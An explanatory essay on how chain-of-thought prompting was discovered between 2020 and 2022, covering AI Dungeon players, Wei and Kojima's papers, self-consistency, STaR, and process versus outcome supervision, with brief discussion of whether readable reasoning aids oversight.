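# Chain-of-thought prompting: how studying model behaviour revealed reasoning ability, and whether readable reasoning was worth the speed-up

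## What a chain of thought is and why writing steps helps a model

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes, in ordinary text, before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a school problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the model answered at once, it gave 27. When its prompt included a similar problem with the working written out, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly. The same model produced both answers without retraining, and only the prompt differed.

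Between 2020 and 2022, people experimenting with language models found that writing out steps helped the models with many kinds of problem. AI laboratories later trained models, now known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought routinely. People disagree about how much the research into drawing out and understanding this reasoning sped up AI progress. Some think it made AI more capable sooner, which left less time to make it safe, while others think somebody would have found the same thing within months anyway. A model that reasons in English also leaves a record for people to check, and people disagree about whether that benefit was big enough, or will last long enough, to make up for whatever speed-up the research caused.

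### Tokens, prompts and training

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, either the likeliest or by a weighted draw. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the theory, set out what happens next: the new token joins the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If f(x) is the token that the model produces after the text x, and a dot stands for joining two pieces of text, then the text after k + 1 steps is

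f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x)), starting from f^0(x) = x.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and the answer. The model has no separate reasoning component. It writes the steps and the answer by the same procedure, and the steps are part of its input when it writes the answer.

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. A few-shot prompt includes solved examples before the new question (Wei and colleagues wrote eight, each with its working). A zero-shot prompt has no examples, just the question and perhaps an instruction such as "let's think step by step". Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out steps using only the wording of the prompt, whether few-shot or zero-shot.

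Training, by contrast, changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. Later training adjusts them for narrower purposes, using examples of good answers or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely. Reasoning models produce long chains of thought mainly because of reinforcement learning.

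Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show an ability that it does not show by default. The ability was latent if the trained model already had it and needed only suitable prompting or sampling to show it. A right answer is good evidence that a model can do a task, barring luck or memorisation, but a wrong answer may mean only that the tester asked in the wrong way. As the pseudonymous writer Gwern puts it in *NN Inner Monologue*, "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Gwern also guesses that models did not write out their steps unprompted because they imitate ordinary prose, in which people rarely show their working.

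### Serial work and the depth of a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. The number of layers is fixed for each model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80.

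A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much serial work it can do, meaning work in which each step needs the result of the step before. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but only layers 21 and above can use a result that appears at layer 20. A longer question adds parallel computation but not serial depth, because the longest path from input to output is still limited by the number of layers (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*). Writing a token does help, because the token re-enters at the first layer and every layer can work on it afresh. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the intuition that the number of serial computations cannot exceed the model's depth without a chain of thought, but can rise to T with T intermediate tokens. The text acts as working memory, which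 *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) identifies as the basis of its value to a human overseer, because any long enough piece of serial reasoning has to pass through it.

A person following a list of instructions for rearranging five cups can get to the end, however long the list, by writing down the arrangement after each move. In one study, He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on a mathematical version of this task, with lists of 8 to 128 moves. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each move solved lists of every length tested. When the experimenters erased this chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, which is one in sixty for the hardest variant. Models trained to answer without a chain did well on short lists but failed on long ones, and extra layers let them handle longer lists before failing.

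### What intermediate tokens add in theory

How much a transformer gains from a chain of thought depends on how many tokens it may write. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve depending on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input, n.

A transformer that writes no intermediate tokens can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. If the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, it therefore cannot do some simple-looking tasks, such as imitating an arbitrary finite-state machine (a device that reads symbols one by one and moves between a limited number of states) or deciding whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. A logarithmic number of tokens, roughly ten for an input of a thousand symbols and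 twenty for a million, adds very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could name no concrete problem on which it helps. The transformer can imitate any finite-state machine once the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input length n, and it can solve the one-way-street problem with a number proportional to n². If the number may grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual formal standard for feasible computation.

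In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. Each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. A fixed-size network can't store the whole tape, so it reconstructs the part it needs. It adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then.

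*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) has since shown that allowing more steps always makes more problems solvable. For any reasonable budget of r steps, at least as large as the input, raising the budget to r^(1+ε) makes some previously unsolvable problems solvable, for any ε above zero, however small.

These theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal weights, under simplifying assumptions about attention and numerical precision. They don't establish what training will find, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to real trained models a central challenge for the field. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas a fixed number of layers can be enough when input length is bounded. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates that, with its construction, 32 layers are enough to imitate a finite-state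 machine on strings of up to 107 symbols, and to determine whether points are connected in a network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. The paper also finds that adding layers increases serial power more efficiently than adding written steps, which is one attraction of recurrent depth, a design that passes activations through the same layers several times.

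The apple problem has two steps. The theory allows a model with dozens of layers to do both without writing them out, so the depth limit cannot be the whole reason the direct answer was wrong.

### Small steps and compounding errors

A plainer explanation covers the short problems. In *NN Inner Monologue* Gwern treats a multi-step problem as a pipeline in which one mistake spoils everything after it. If each of n steps succeeds with probability P, the whole chain succeeds with probability P^n. For five steps at 90% reliability:

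0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If the reliability of each step rises to 99%, the chance that all five steps succeed rises to about 95%. This modest gain on each step means the model fails one time in twenty instead of two times in five. Writing the steps out plausibly brings such a gain, because "what is 23 − 20?" is an easier and far more familiar question than the whole problem. Gwern guesses that without written steps the same improvement might take a model more than ten times as large. The example also suggests why very small models gained little from the method, because at 50% per step, all five steps succeed only about 3% of the time.

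This toy account assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to correct one, though reasoning models do. Like the depth account, it predicts that written steps should help most on multi-step problems.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave three small open models the same questions under two conditions, one with room for little more than an answer and one with room for up to 2,048 tokens of working. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 rose from 23.1% to 91.1% with working. On a set of school science questions, which mostly call for a remembered fact, it scored 90.5% both ways. In programming, working lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 29 percentage points but raised the 32-billion-parameter version's by 23. This is a single-author study,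 and the science questions may have been in the models' pretraining data, which would raise their scores when answering directly. The results fit both explanations but can't separate them, because problems with more steps demand more depth and more reliability at once.

The content of the steps can matter, beyond the extra computing time they give the model. Some researchers have got gains from meaningless filler tokens, although a row of dots did not help the models that Wei et al. tested in 2022. He et al. tested reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics. Erasing the finished chain before the model answered lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, while shuffling the individual tokens was as bad as erasing the chain. Copying explains part of this, because a finished chain usually states the answer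 somewhere. But the models could not make up the loss in the single pass that remained, so they relied on the chain to solve these problems.

The theorems would hold just as well for a chain written in a code no person could read. Korbak and colleagues argue that today's chains are mostly legible because models learn from human writing and keep using words roughly as people do.

### Studying behaviour and studying internals

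Wei and colleagues made their discovery about the apples by changing the input and reading the output, without needing access to the inside of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this behavioural study, in which the researcher collects pairs of inputs and outputs and treats the model as a black box. Mechanistic study examines the weights and the activations, the numbers that pass through the layers as the model runs, to find out how the model computes the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same distinction between what a model does in response to an input and how it generates the response.

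To study the apple problem, a behavioural researcher might change the numbers, add an irrelevant sentence or remove the worked example, and record how the model's answers change. A mechanistic researcher would search the model's activations for the intermediate result, 3, overwrite it with a 4, and see whether the model now answers 10.

Research on prompting studies how models behave, and the dispute over speed depends partly on whether that counts as research into understanding them. There is a fair case that it does. It uncovered a large and general fact about language models that, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, nobody had predicted. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of behavioural work, also lists finding principles for how models work, both behaviourally and mechanistically, among the field's aims. On a stricter view, a prompt that raises a score is a better way of using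 a model but leaves its workings as obscure as before. Wei and colleagues partly concede this. They call the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but add that a full account of the computation behind an answer remains an open question. The classification affects who is responsible for any speed-up. If prompting research counts as research into understanding, the speed-up was a downside of trying to understand AI. Otherwise, it came from ordinary work on capabilities, and the people who study activations and weights had no part in it.

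The chain of thought is hard to classify as either behaviour or internal computation. When He and colleagues erased or shuffled one, they changed only text, so the experiment was behavioural by definition. But the text was also the model's working memory, so changing it interfered with the computation halfway through.

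## How step-by-step prompting was found, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, 116 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that it was weak at arithmetic, getting 29% of two-digit multiplications and 9% of five-digit additions right. The solved examples in these prompts gave only the answers, without the working. Within about two months, people outside OpenAI had found that GPT-3 did much better at such problems when the text led it through the working.

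### A game and a message board

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. In July 2020 its developers gave paying players a version of GPT-3, which they named Dragon, and offered newcomers a free week. OpenAI was still restricting direct access to GPT-3, so for many people the game was the easiest way to try it.

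Some of the players soon tested Dragon on arithmetic. It failed most of the problems when asked for the answer directly. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, players and other early users found that month that they could get the right answer by inventing a conversation in which a character solves the problem step by step. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a character might multiply 47 by 30 to get 1,410 and 47 by 6 to get 282, then add the two to get 1,692.

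The evidence for this survives mostly as screenshots and old threads from 4chan, an anonymous message board. Gwern's reading list, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, has three such items from 2020. In one, players talk to Holo the Wise Wolf, from a Japanese series of novels. In another, the arithmetic is part of a scenario about Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. The characters probably mattered because, in a story where someone patiently explains a sum, the most likely next sentence is the next step of the explanation.

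A story helped only if it led the model to write out the working. One user wanted the model to balance parentheses, which means closing every bracket that a string of symbols has opened, and offered a character $1,000 to learn how. The characters did very badly, even those the user described as mathematicians. The model tended to write that a character called Bob had put the correct answer on the blackboard, without giving the answer. It did better when the user said that he was reading about how to balance parentheses, which led it to write out the method.

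The trick spread quickly. On 17 July 2020 a Twitter user called kleptid posted several examples, including one in which GPT-3 learned to try possible answers one at a time and check each, as a simple computer program would. Another user, inspired by a dialogue from AI Dungeon, tried to get GPT-3 to judge parity, that is, whether a string of digits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Explaining parity was not enough, but once the user also explained how to find it by counting the 1s, the model "sort of walks itself through decently". On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a user called blixt recommended having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in brackets. Also on 17 July, Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3 users of his maxim about sampling and knowledge.

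Alex Reisner brought the story to a wide audience in April 2026 with an article in The Atlantic, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*. Some retellings of the article date the discovery to 2022, but Reisner dates it to 2020, which matches the dates on the posts. He also claims that the AI industry is merely copying the gamers' trick. That is fair to the extent that the gamers used the prompting method before the industry adopted it, but it leaves out the training that later turned the method into reasoning models. It is also not certain that a 4chan user was the first to discover the method, since people with direct access to GPT-3 were trying similar things in the same weeks.

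The posts showed that step-by-step dialogue could work, but not how often, because players could retry until they got a good reply and they posted the replies that impressed them. A player who knew the answer could also steer the character towards it without meaning to. Nick Walton, the game's co-creator, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned in August that AI Dungeon was a poor test of GPT-3. The developers had trained Dragon further on their own data and tuned its settings for stories. They also used GPT-2 to write the first reply to any custom prompt, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service, so a player who asked one question and gave up had tested GPT-2 instead of GPT-3. Walton's warning casts more doubt on the reported failures than on the successes, because adapting a model to adventure stories was unlikely to make it better at sums than plain GPT-3.

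### Splitting a task between copies of the model

Zachary Robertson described a more systematic version of the idea in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. He reported that he could get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means solving a problem by solving a smaller problem of the same kind. To add up 3, 5 and 8, a recursive method sets the 3 aside, adds up the rest, and then puts the 3 back:

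sum(3, 5, 8) = 3 + sum(5, 8) = 3 + (5 + sum(8)) = 3 + (5 + 8) = 16

Robertson proposed combining several instances of GPT-3, with one splitting up a problem and others handling the parts. In the same post, he said that GPT-3 could itself suggest how to do this. This arrangement divides the steps among several instances, whereas a chain of thought does not, but both rely on the model managing small steps when it could not manage the whole problem.

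Robertson said he wanted to show, with a toy example, how to amplify what GPT-3 could do. On that forum, "amplify" referred to amplification, a method that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, had proposed for supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors. In this method, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a weaker model, and combines the answers. Robertson called his idea "un-original" and claimed only that his implementation was the first he knew of. He thought any patient person with an hour to spare could reproduce it.

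Robertson ran at least part of the demonstration in AI Dungeon, so Walton's warning applies to it too. One reader of the post complained that it was hard to tell which words were Robertson's and which were the model's. Robertson then marked them, though he admitted that some ambiguity remained where the model had completed his own text. This is a problem for any claim of this kind, because the more of the working a person supplies, the less the result shows about the model.

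The post attracted little notice. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a digest of Reisner's article, reports that Robertson presented the work in September 2020, later became a doctoral student at Stanford, and barely remembered the post when someone pointed it out to him. The digest is the only source for the September date. Robertson's slides, *GPT3* (2020), list programming a website and medical diagnosis among the things the model could do "out of the box".

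### Prompts, rationales and scratchpads

In February 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, a paper that drew on some of what GPT-3's users had learned. They thought that the usual way of testing GPT-3, with a handful of solved examples, might not show what it could do. In French-to-English translation, for example, OpenAI's prompt with ten example translations did worse than a bare prompt that labelled one line as French and the next as English, apparently because GPT-3 treated the ten examples as a narrative to continue. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that in such cases the examples help the model locate a task it has already learned, rather than teach it the task, and that other wording may do this better. They also discussed starting the model's reply with a sentence that proposes to solve the problem by splitting it into steps.

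Other researchers had for years used training to get models to write out steps. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling and colleagues (2017) trained a model from scratch to write a rationale, an explanation in words and symbols, before giving the answer to an algebra problem. In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and the GSM8K problems, which much of the later work used. Each problem came with a step-by-step solution written by a person. They trained GPT-3 on these solutions and trained a second model, the verifier, to judge whether a proposed solution was right. At test time the first model wrote many solutions and the verifier chose among them. The system solved 55% of the problems, nearly twice as many as a GPT-3 trained only on the solutions. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

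Nye and colleagues (2021) came closer to the players' discovery in *Show Your Work*. Their starting point was that a transformer does limited computation before each token, which hampers it in tasks such as adding long numbers or predicting what a program will do. So they gave the models a scratchpad, a stretch of text for intermediate results before the answer. It recorded each digit and carry of an addition, or the values of a program's variables after each line ran. Most of their experiments trained the models to use the scratchpad, but they were surprised to find that the models could do some of this from a few examples in the prompt, without that training.

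By the end of 2021, the components of chain-of-thought prompting had appeared in print or on public forums. But nobody had yet tested a range of large models on many kinds of problem, changed only whether the examples in the prompt included intermediate steps, and measured the difference.

### Eight worked examples

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google presented chain-of-thought prompting as a combination of two existing methods. Training models on rationales worked, but somebody had to write a large number of good ones. Prompting with a few examples took little work, but it did badly on reasoning and often did not improve much as models grew. They set out to explore how the reasoning ability of large models "can be unlocked", and traced the idea to Ling, Cobbe and the work on prompting. *NN Inner Monologue*, by contrast, counts their paper and the one on scratchpads among several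 rediscoveries of what users had found in 2020.

The experiment compared two kinds of prompt. The control contained eight questions with their answers, and the chain-of-thought prompt added a few sentences of working before each answer. The researchers wrote these examples by hand, did not tune them, and used the same eight for four of the five sets of arithmetic problems. The fifth set was multiple-choice, so they took four examples from its training data instead. They tested five families of models, ranging from 350 million weights to the 540 billion of PaLM, Google's largest. They always took the model's most likely next token, so they could not choose the best of several random outputs.

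Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from about 18% to 57%, slightly above the 55% that Cobbe and colleagues had reached with a trained model and a trained verifier. The result was notable mainly because it took only eight handwritten examples, whereas the earlier system had needed thousands of written solutions and two rounds of training. PaLM came out in April 2022, so this result belongs to a revised version of the paper. The largest GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K also more than doubled. PaLM set new records on SVAMP and MAWPS with chain-of-thought prompting, though it had already beaten the old SVAMP record without it.

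The gain depended on the difficulty of the problem and the size of the model. On the easiest arithmetic problems, which take a single step, written working made almost no difference or lowered the score slightly. Small models didn't benefit at any level of difficulty. They wrote fluent but illogical chains, and often did worse than when they answered directly. The method began to help only at around 100 billion weights. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, which helps explain why players found the trick in the month they got access to a version of GPT-3, and not during the half year when the game ran on GPT-2.

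Wei and colleagues also read a sample of the chains. Of 50 that led LaMDA 137B, another Google model, to a right answer on GSM8K, 48 were sound throughout and two had reached it by coincidence. Of 50 that led to a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, with a calculation error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step, and the other 54% misunderstood the question or were incoherent. In a comparison of two sizes of PaLM, the model with 540 billion weights avoided many of the missing steps and misunderstandings found in the chains of the model with 62 billion.

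Three further experiments tested rival explanations of the gain, each by changing what the examples in the prompt contained:

- **The equation only.** Perhaps the working helps only because it yields an equation to calculate. Prompts that asked for just the equation did little for GSM8K, whose questions are hard to turn directly into an equation. On problems of one or two steps they did help.
- **Extra tokens only.** The model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it would have needed, which gave it more tokens but no content. It scored about the same as with no working at all.
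- **The reasoning after the answer.** If the worked examples merely reminded the model of relevant knowledge, it should not matter where they put the working. When the chain came after the answer, too late for the model to use it, the gain vanished.

The last result is the most informative about the method because the content of the examples stays nearly the same and only the order changes. It shows that the model had to write the steps before the answer to benefit from them. The dots are weaker evidence, since they show only that these models did not benefit from empty tokens they had not been trained to use.

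Prompting results from that period had a reputation for fragility. Other researchers had found that reordering the examples in a prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4% on a test of whether film reviews were favourable. To check that their own result did not depend on lucky wording, Wei and colleagues had two co-authors write new chains of thought for the same questions and had one author write a more concise set. They also tried three sets of examples taken at random from GSM8K's training problems. The scores varied, but every version clearly beat the prompt whose examples showed no working.

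The method also worked outside arithmetic. The paper's examples include working out a date, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, tracking whether a coin is heads up after several people may have flipped it, and turning a request to a robot into a list of actions. One worked example pairs the question of whether a pear would sink in water with the reasoning that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so the pear would float.

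### A single sentence

With few-shot prompts, it was unclear whether the worked examples were teaching the model how to reason. In May 2022 Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, removed the examples and put only the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. They reported the results in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*.

Their procedure had two stages. In the first, the model received the question and that sentence, and wrote its reasoning. In the second, it received all of this text followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and completed the phrase with a number. Free reasoning can end in many ways, so the second stage served only to extract the answer in a form that a program could mark.

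Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Eight worked examples with their chains of thought did better, bringing the same model to 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. But the single sentence accounted for most of the gain, even though it contained no information about arithmetic.

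"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" also tested other sentences on MultiArith. The one that Reynolds and McDonell had discussed in 2021, about splitting the problem into steps, reached about 72%. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%. A remark about the beautiful day scored 13.1%, lower than adding no sentence. So the wording mattered, and the effective wordings all made working the natural thing to write next. A prompt that could produce most of this gain had therefore been in print for fifteen months, although the model on which it worked so well was newer.

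Kojima and colleagues hoped their result would encourage people to explore the knowledge hidden inside large models before building training sets or writing examples for them.

### What the published scores had missed

In each of these comparisons, the score changed greatly while the weights stayed the same, so the lower score reflected the poor prompt as well as the model's ability. The prompt also mattered outside arithmetic. The GPT-3 paper reported a result slightly below chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Users later got above 70% by rewriting the prompt.

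The same mistake could distort forecasts. With ordinary prompting, scores on hard arithmetic barely rose with model size, so a forecaster might have concluded that larger models would not learn to reason. Scores rose steeply with chain-of-thought prompting once the models were large enough. *NN Inner Monologue* calls this "hidden scaling", meaning that the models were improving in a way the standard test did not measure.

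Gwern's maxim should be applied with care. If a failure never proves that a model lacks an ability, no experiment can refute the claim that some untried prompt would reveal it. A success also needs controls, because the person writing the prompt may have done the reasoning instead of the model. The players had successes in July 2020, and Wei and Kojima later added the controls, with fixed prompts, large sets of questions and a comparison that changed only one thing. Their results don't settle how much of the ability came from the models' original training and how much from the instruction-following that OpenAI added later.

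*NN Inner Monologue* claims that nobody predicted the effect. This is good evidence but not proof, because it is one well-placed observer's account of a whole field. The claim is also too broad. Ling and Cobbe had good reason to expect that training on written steps would help, and Christiano's amplification assumed that a weak model could contribute to a hard task if somebody divided it up. The surprise was that an ordinary model, not trained to show its working, would do so on request and become much more accurate as a result. Even OpenAI had published GPT-3's arithmetic scores without trying such a request.

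The paper by Wei and colleagues came twenty months after the GPT-3 paper, and step-by-step prompting had been on public forums for about eighteen of those months. The people who found it had different purposes. The researchers mostly wanted to get better results from the models or to find out how capable they were. No one in this sequence gave the oversight of AI as the main reason for the work, although Wei and colleagues listed a readable "window" into the model's behaviour as the second of the method's four attractions.

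| Date | Who | Method | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI Dungeon players on 4chan | Had a character in the game work through a sum step by step | None stated |
| 2020 | Robertson | Split a task recursively between instances of GPT-3 | Show how to amplify GPT-3's capabilities |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | Reworded prompts, including one that proposes to split the problem into steps | Probe abilities that standard few-shot tests may miss |
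| November 2021 | Nye and colleagues | Trained models, and sometimes only prompted them, to write intermediate results on a scratchpad | Let models carry out computations of many steps |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | Put eight worked examples in the prompt | Unlock the reasoning ability of large models |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues | Added "Let's think step by step" after the question | Explore the knowledge hidden in models before training them further |

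## From a prompting method to trained reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting did not change a model's weights. The user had to ask for the reasoning each time, and the model could write only the kind of reasoning it had already learned in training. Over the next three years, researchers learned to get better answers from a prompted model by sampling many chains, and then to train models on their own successful chains. Large-scale reinforcement learning then produced models that reason at length without a special prompt.

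### Many chains and a vote

Wei and colleagues had taken the model's likeliest token at every step, which gives one chain per question, and one slip in that chain can spoil the answer. Two months later a Google team that overlapped with theirs had the model attempt each question many times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, describe a procedure of three steps:

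1. Give the model the question with a chain-of-thought prompt. For arithmetic they reused the eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written.
2. Sample many chains (40 in the main experiments), picking each token by a weighted draw so that the chains differ.
3. Ignore the reasoning, count the final answers and return the most common one.

Voting works because wrong chains tend to reach different answers. Suppose 40% of a model's chains reach the right answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%. One chain is then wrong 60% of the time, but a vote among 40 chains will almost always pick the right answer. Voting can't help when most of the chains reach the same wrong answer.

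Self-consistency raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It raised the score of a later version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Small models gained much less. The score of one with 20 billion weights rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting chains by the probability the model assigned them. This made almost no difference (74.1%, against 74.4% without weighting), because the model gave nearly the same probability to right and wrong chains. A trained verifier, like the one Cobbe and colleagues had used, could therefore still be useful. Self-consistency also needs questions with a single short answer, so that a program can tell when two answers agree, and generating 40 chains takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one.

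The prompts and the practice of leaving the model's weights unchanged came from prompting research. The new element was a way to raise accuracy by using extra computation while the model answers, which researchers now call test-time compute.

### Training on chains that worked

Also in March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used prompting to make training data. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, spares people the work of writing thousands of solutions. It needs only a few examples and a large set of questions with known answers:

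1. Prompt the model with about ten worked examples, and have it write a chain and an answer for every question in the set.
2. Keep the chains that end in the right answer and discard the others.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the right answer as a hint and ask for a chain that leads there. Keep this chain too if it arrives, but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model, which means training it further, on all the chains kept.
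5. Repeat from step 1 with the improved model until its scores stop rising.

Without the hints in step 3, the model would train only on its successes. It would learn nothing from the questions it can't yet solve, so it would soon stop improving.

The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with a chain-of-thought prompt, 60.0% after training on answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, had scored 73.0% after training on answers. On GSM8K, a chain-of-thought prompt barely raised GPT-J's score (3.1%, against 3.0% without written steps), as one would expect of a model far below the size at which such prompts began to help. STaR raised the score to 10.7%, which was still poor, but training on its own chains had made written steps useful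 to the model.

STaR works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. Zelikman and colleagues could not make it work with GPT-2 even on addition, because the model produced too few right answers to learn from. They also found that when they sampled more freely to collect more chains, more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning, and training on those chains made the model worse.

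The paper also points out that the loop approximates a standard form of reinforcement learning. Discarding the chains that led to wrong answers has the same effect as giving them a reward of 0 and the rest a reward of 1. STaR took its starting chains from few-shot prompting and added a way for the model to get better at writing them.

Other researchers soon extended it. According to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by replacing the known answer with the model's own majority answer, so the loop could run on questions without an answer key. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists about half a dozen other variants, including one that adds a verifier trained on both right and wrong solutions.

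### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Researchers asked a model how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave the right answer, 12. STaR would have kept this chain because its final answer was right, and trained the model to write more like it.

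The example comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They compared two ways to train a model that writes out its steps. Outcome supervision rewards the model for a correct final answer, and process supervision rewards it for each correct step.

They used the GSM8K problems and a model with 70 billion weights. For outcome supervision, they ran a version of STaR, in which the model learned from its own chains that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written for GSM8K. They also trained reward models (verifiers) to choose among 96 attempts at each question. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, while a process reward model learns to predict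 whether the steps so far are correct. To train the process reward model, they had people mark the first serious mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions.

They then measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of questions the system gets wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with a right answer in which people found at least one wrong step.

| How the model learned | How the system chose its answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
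|---|---|---|---|
| From its own right-answer chains | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own right-answer chains | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model trained on answers alone more often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning. The figures for trace error are rough. The 19.8%, for example, could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether one human judge or two had to object to a step for it to count as an error.

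The outcome reward models were trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer, yet their predictions agreed more with human judgements of the steps (85%) than with the outcomes (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. When they trained the prompted model on an outcome reward model's scores instead of directly on right answers, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a related idea, in which a model rewarded only for judging outcomes correctly also becomes better at checking steps.

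### A larger test, and the safety case

In May 2023 OpenAI published a bigger comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It used the MATH dataset, whose problems are much harder than those in GSM8K, and models built on GPT-4. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the best one. The experiment therefore tested how well each kind of supervision trains the reward model, and did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

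People labelled each step of the solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions. To avoid wasting effort on obvious errors, the researchers mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had wrong final answers. In a smaller simulation, each label collected this way was as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones.

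The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A five-step solution with 0.99 for every step scores about 0.95, but if one step gets only 0.3, the score falls to about 0.29. The same multiplication gives the P^n of compounding errors, but here it helps find the chain least likely to contain a mistake.

The process reward model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, beating both the outcome reward model and majority voting. On 234 questions from mathematics, physics and chemistry exams too recent to be in the pretraining data, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

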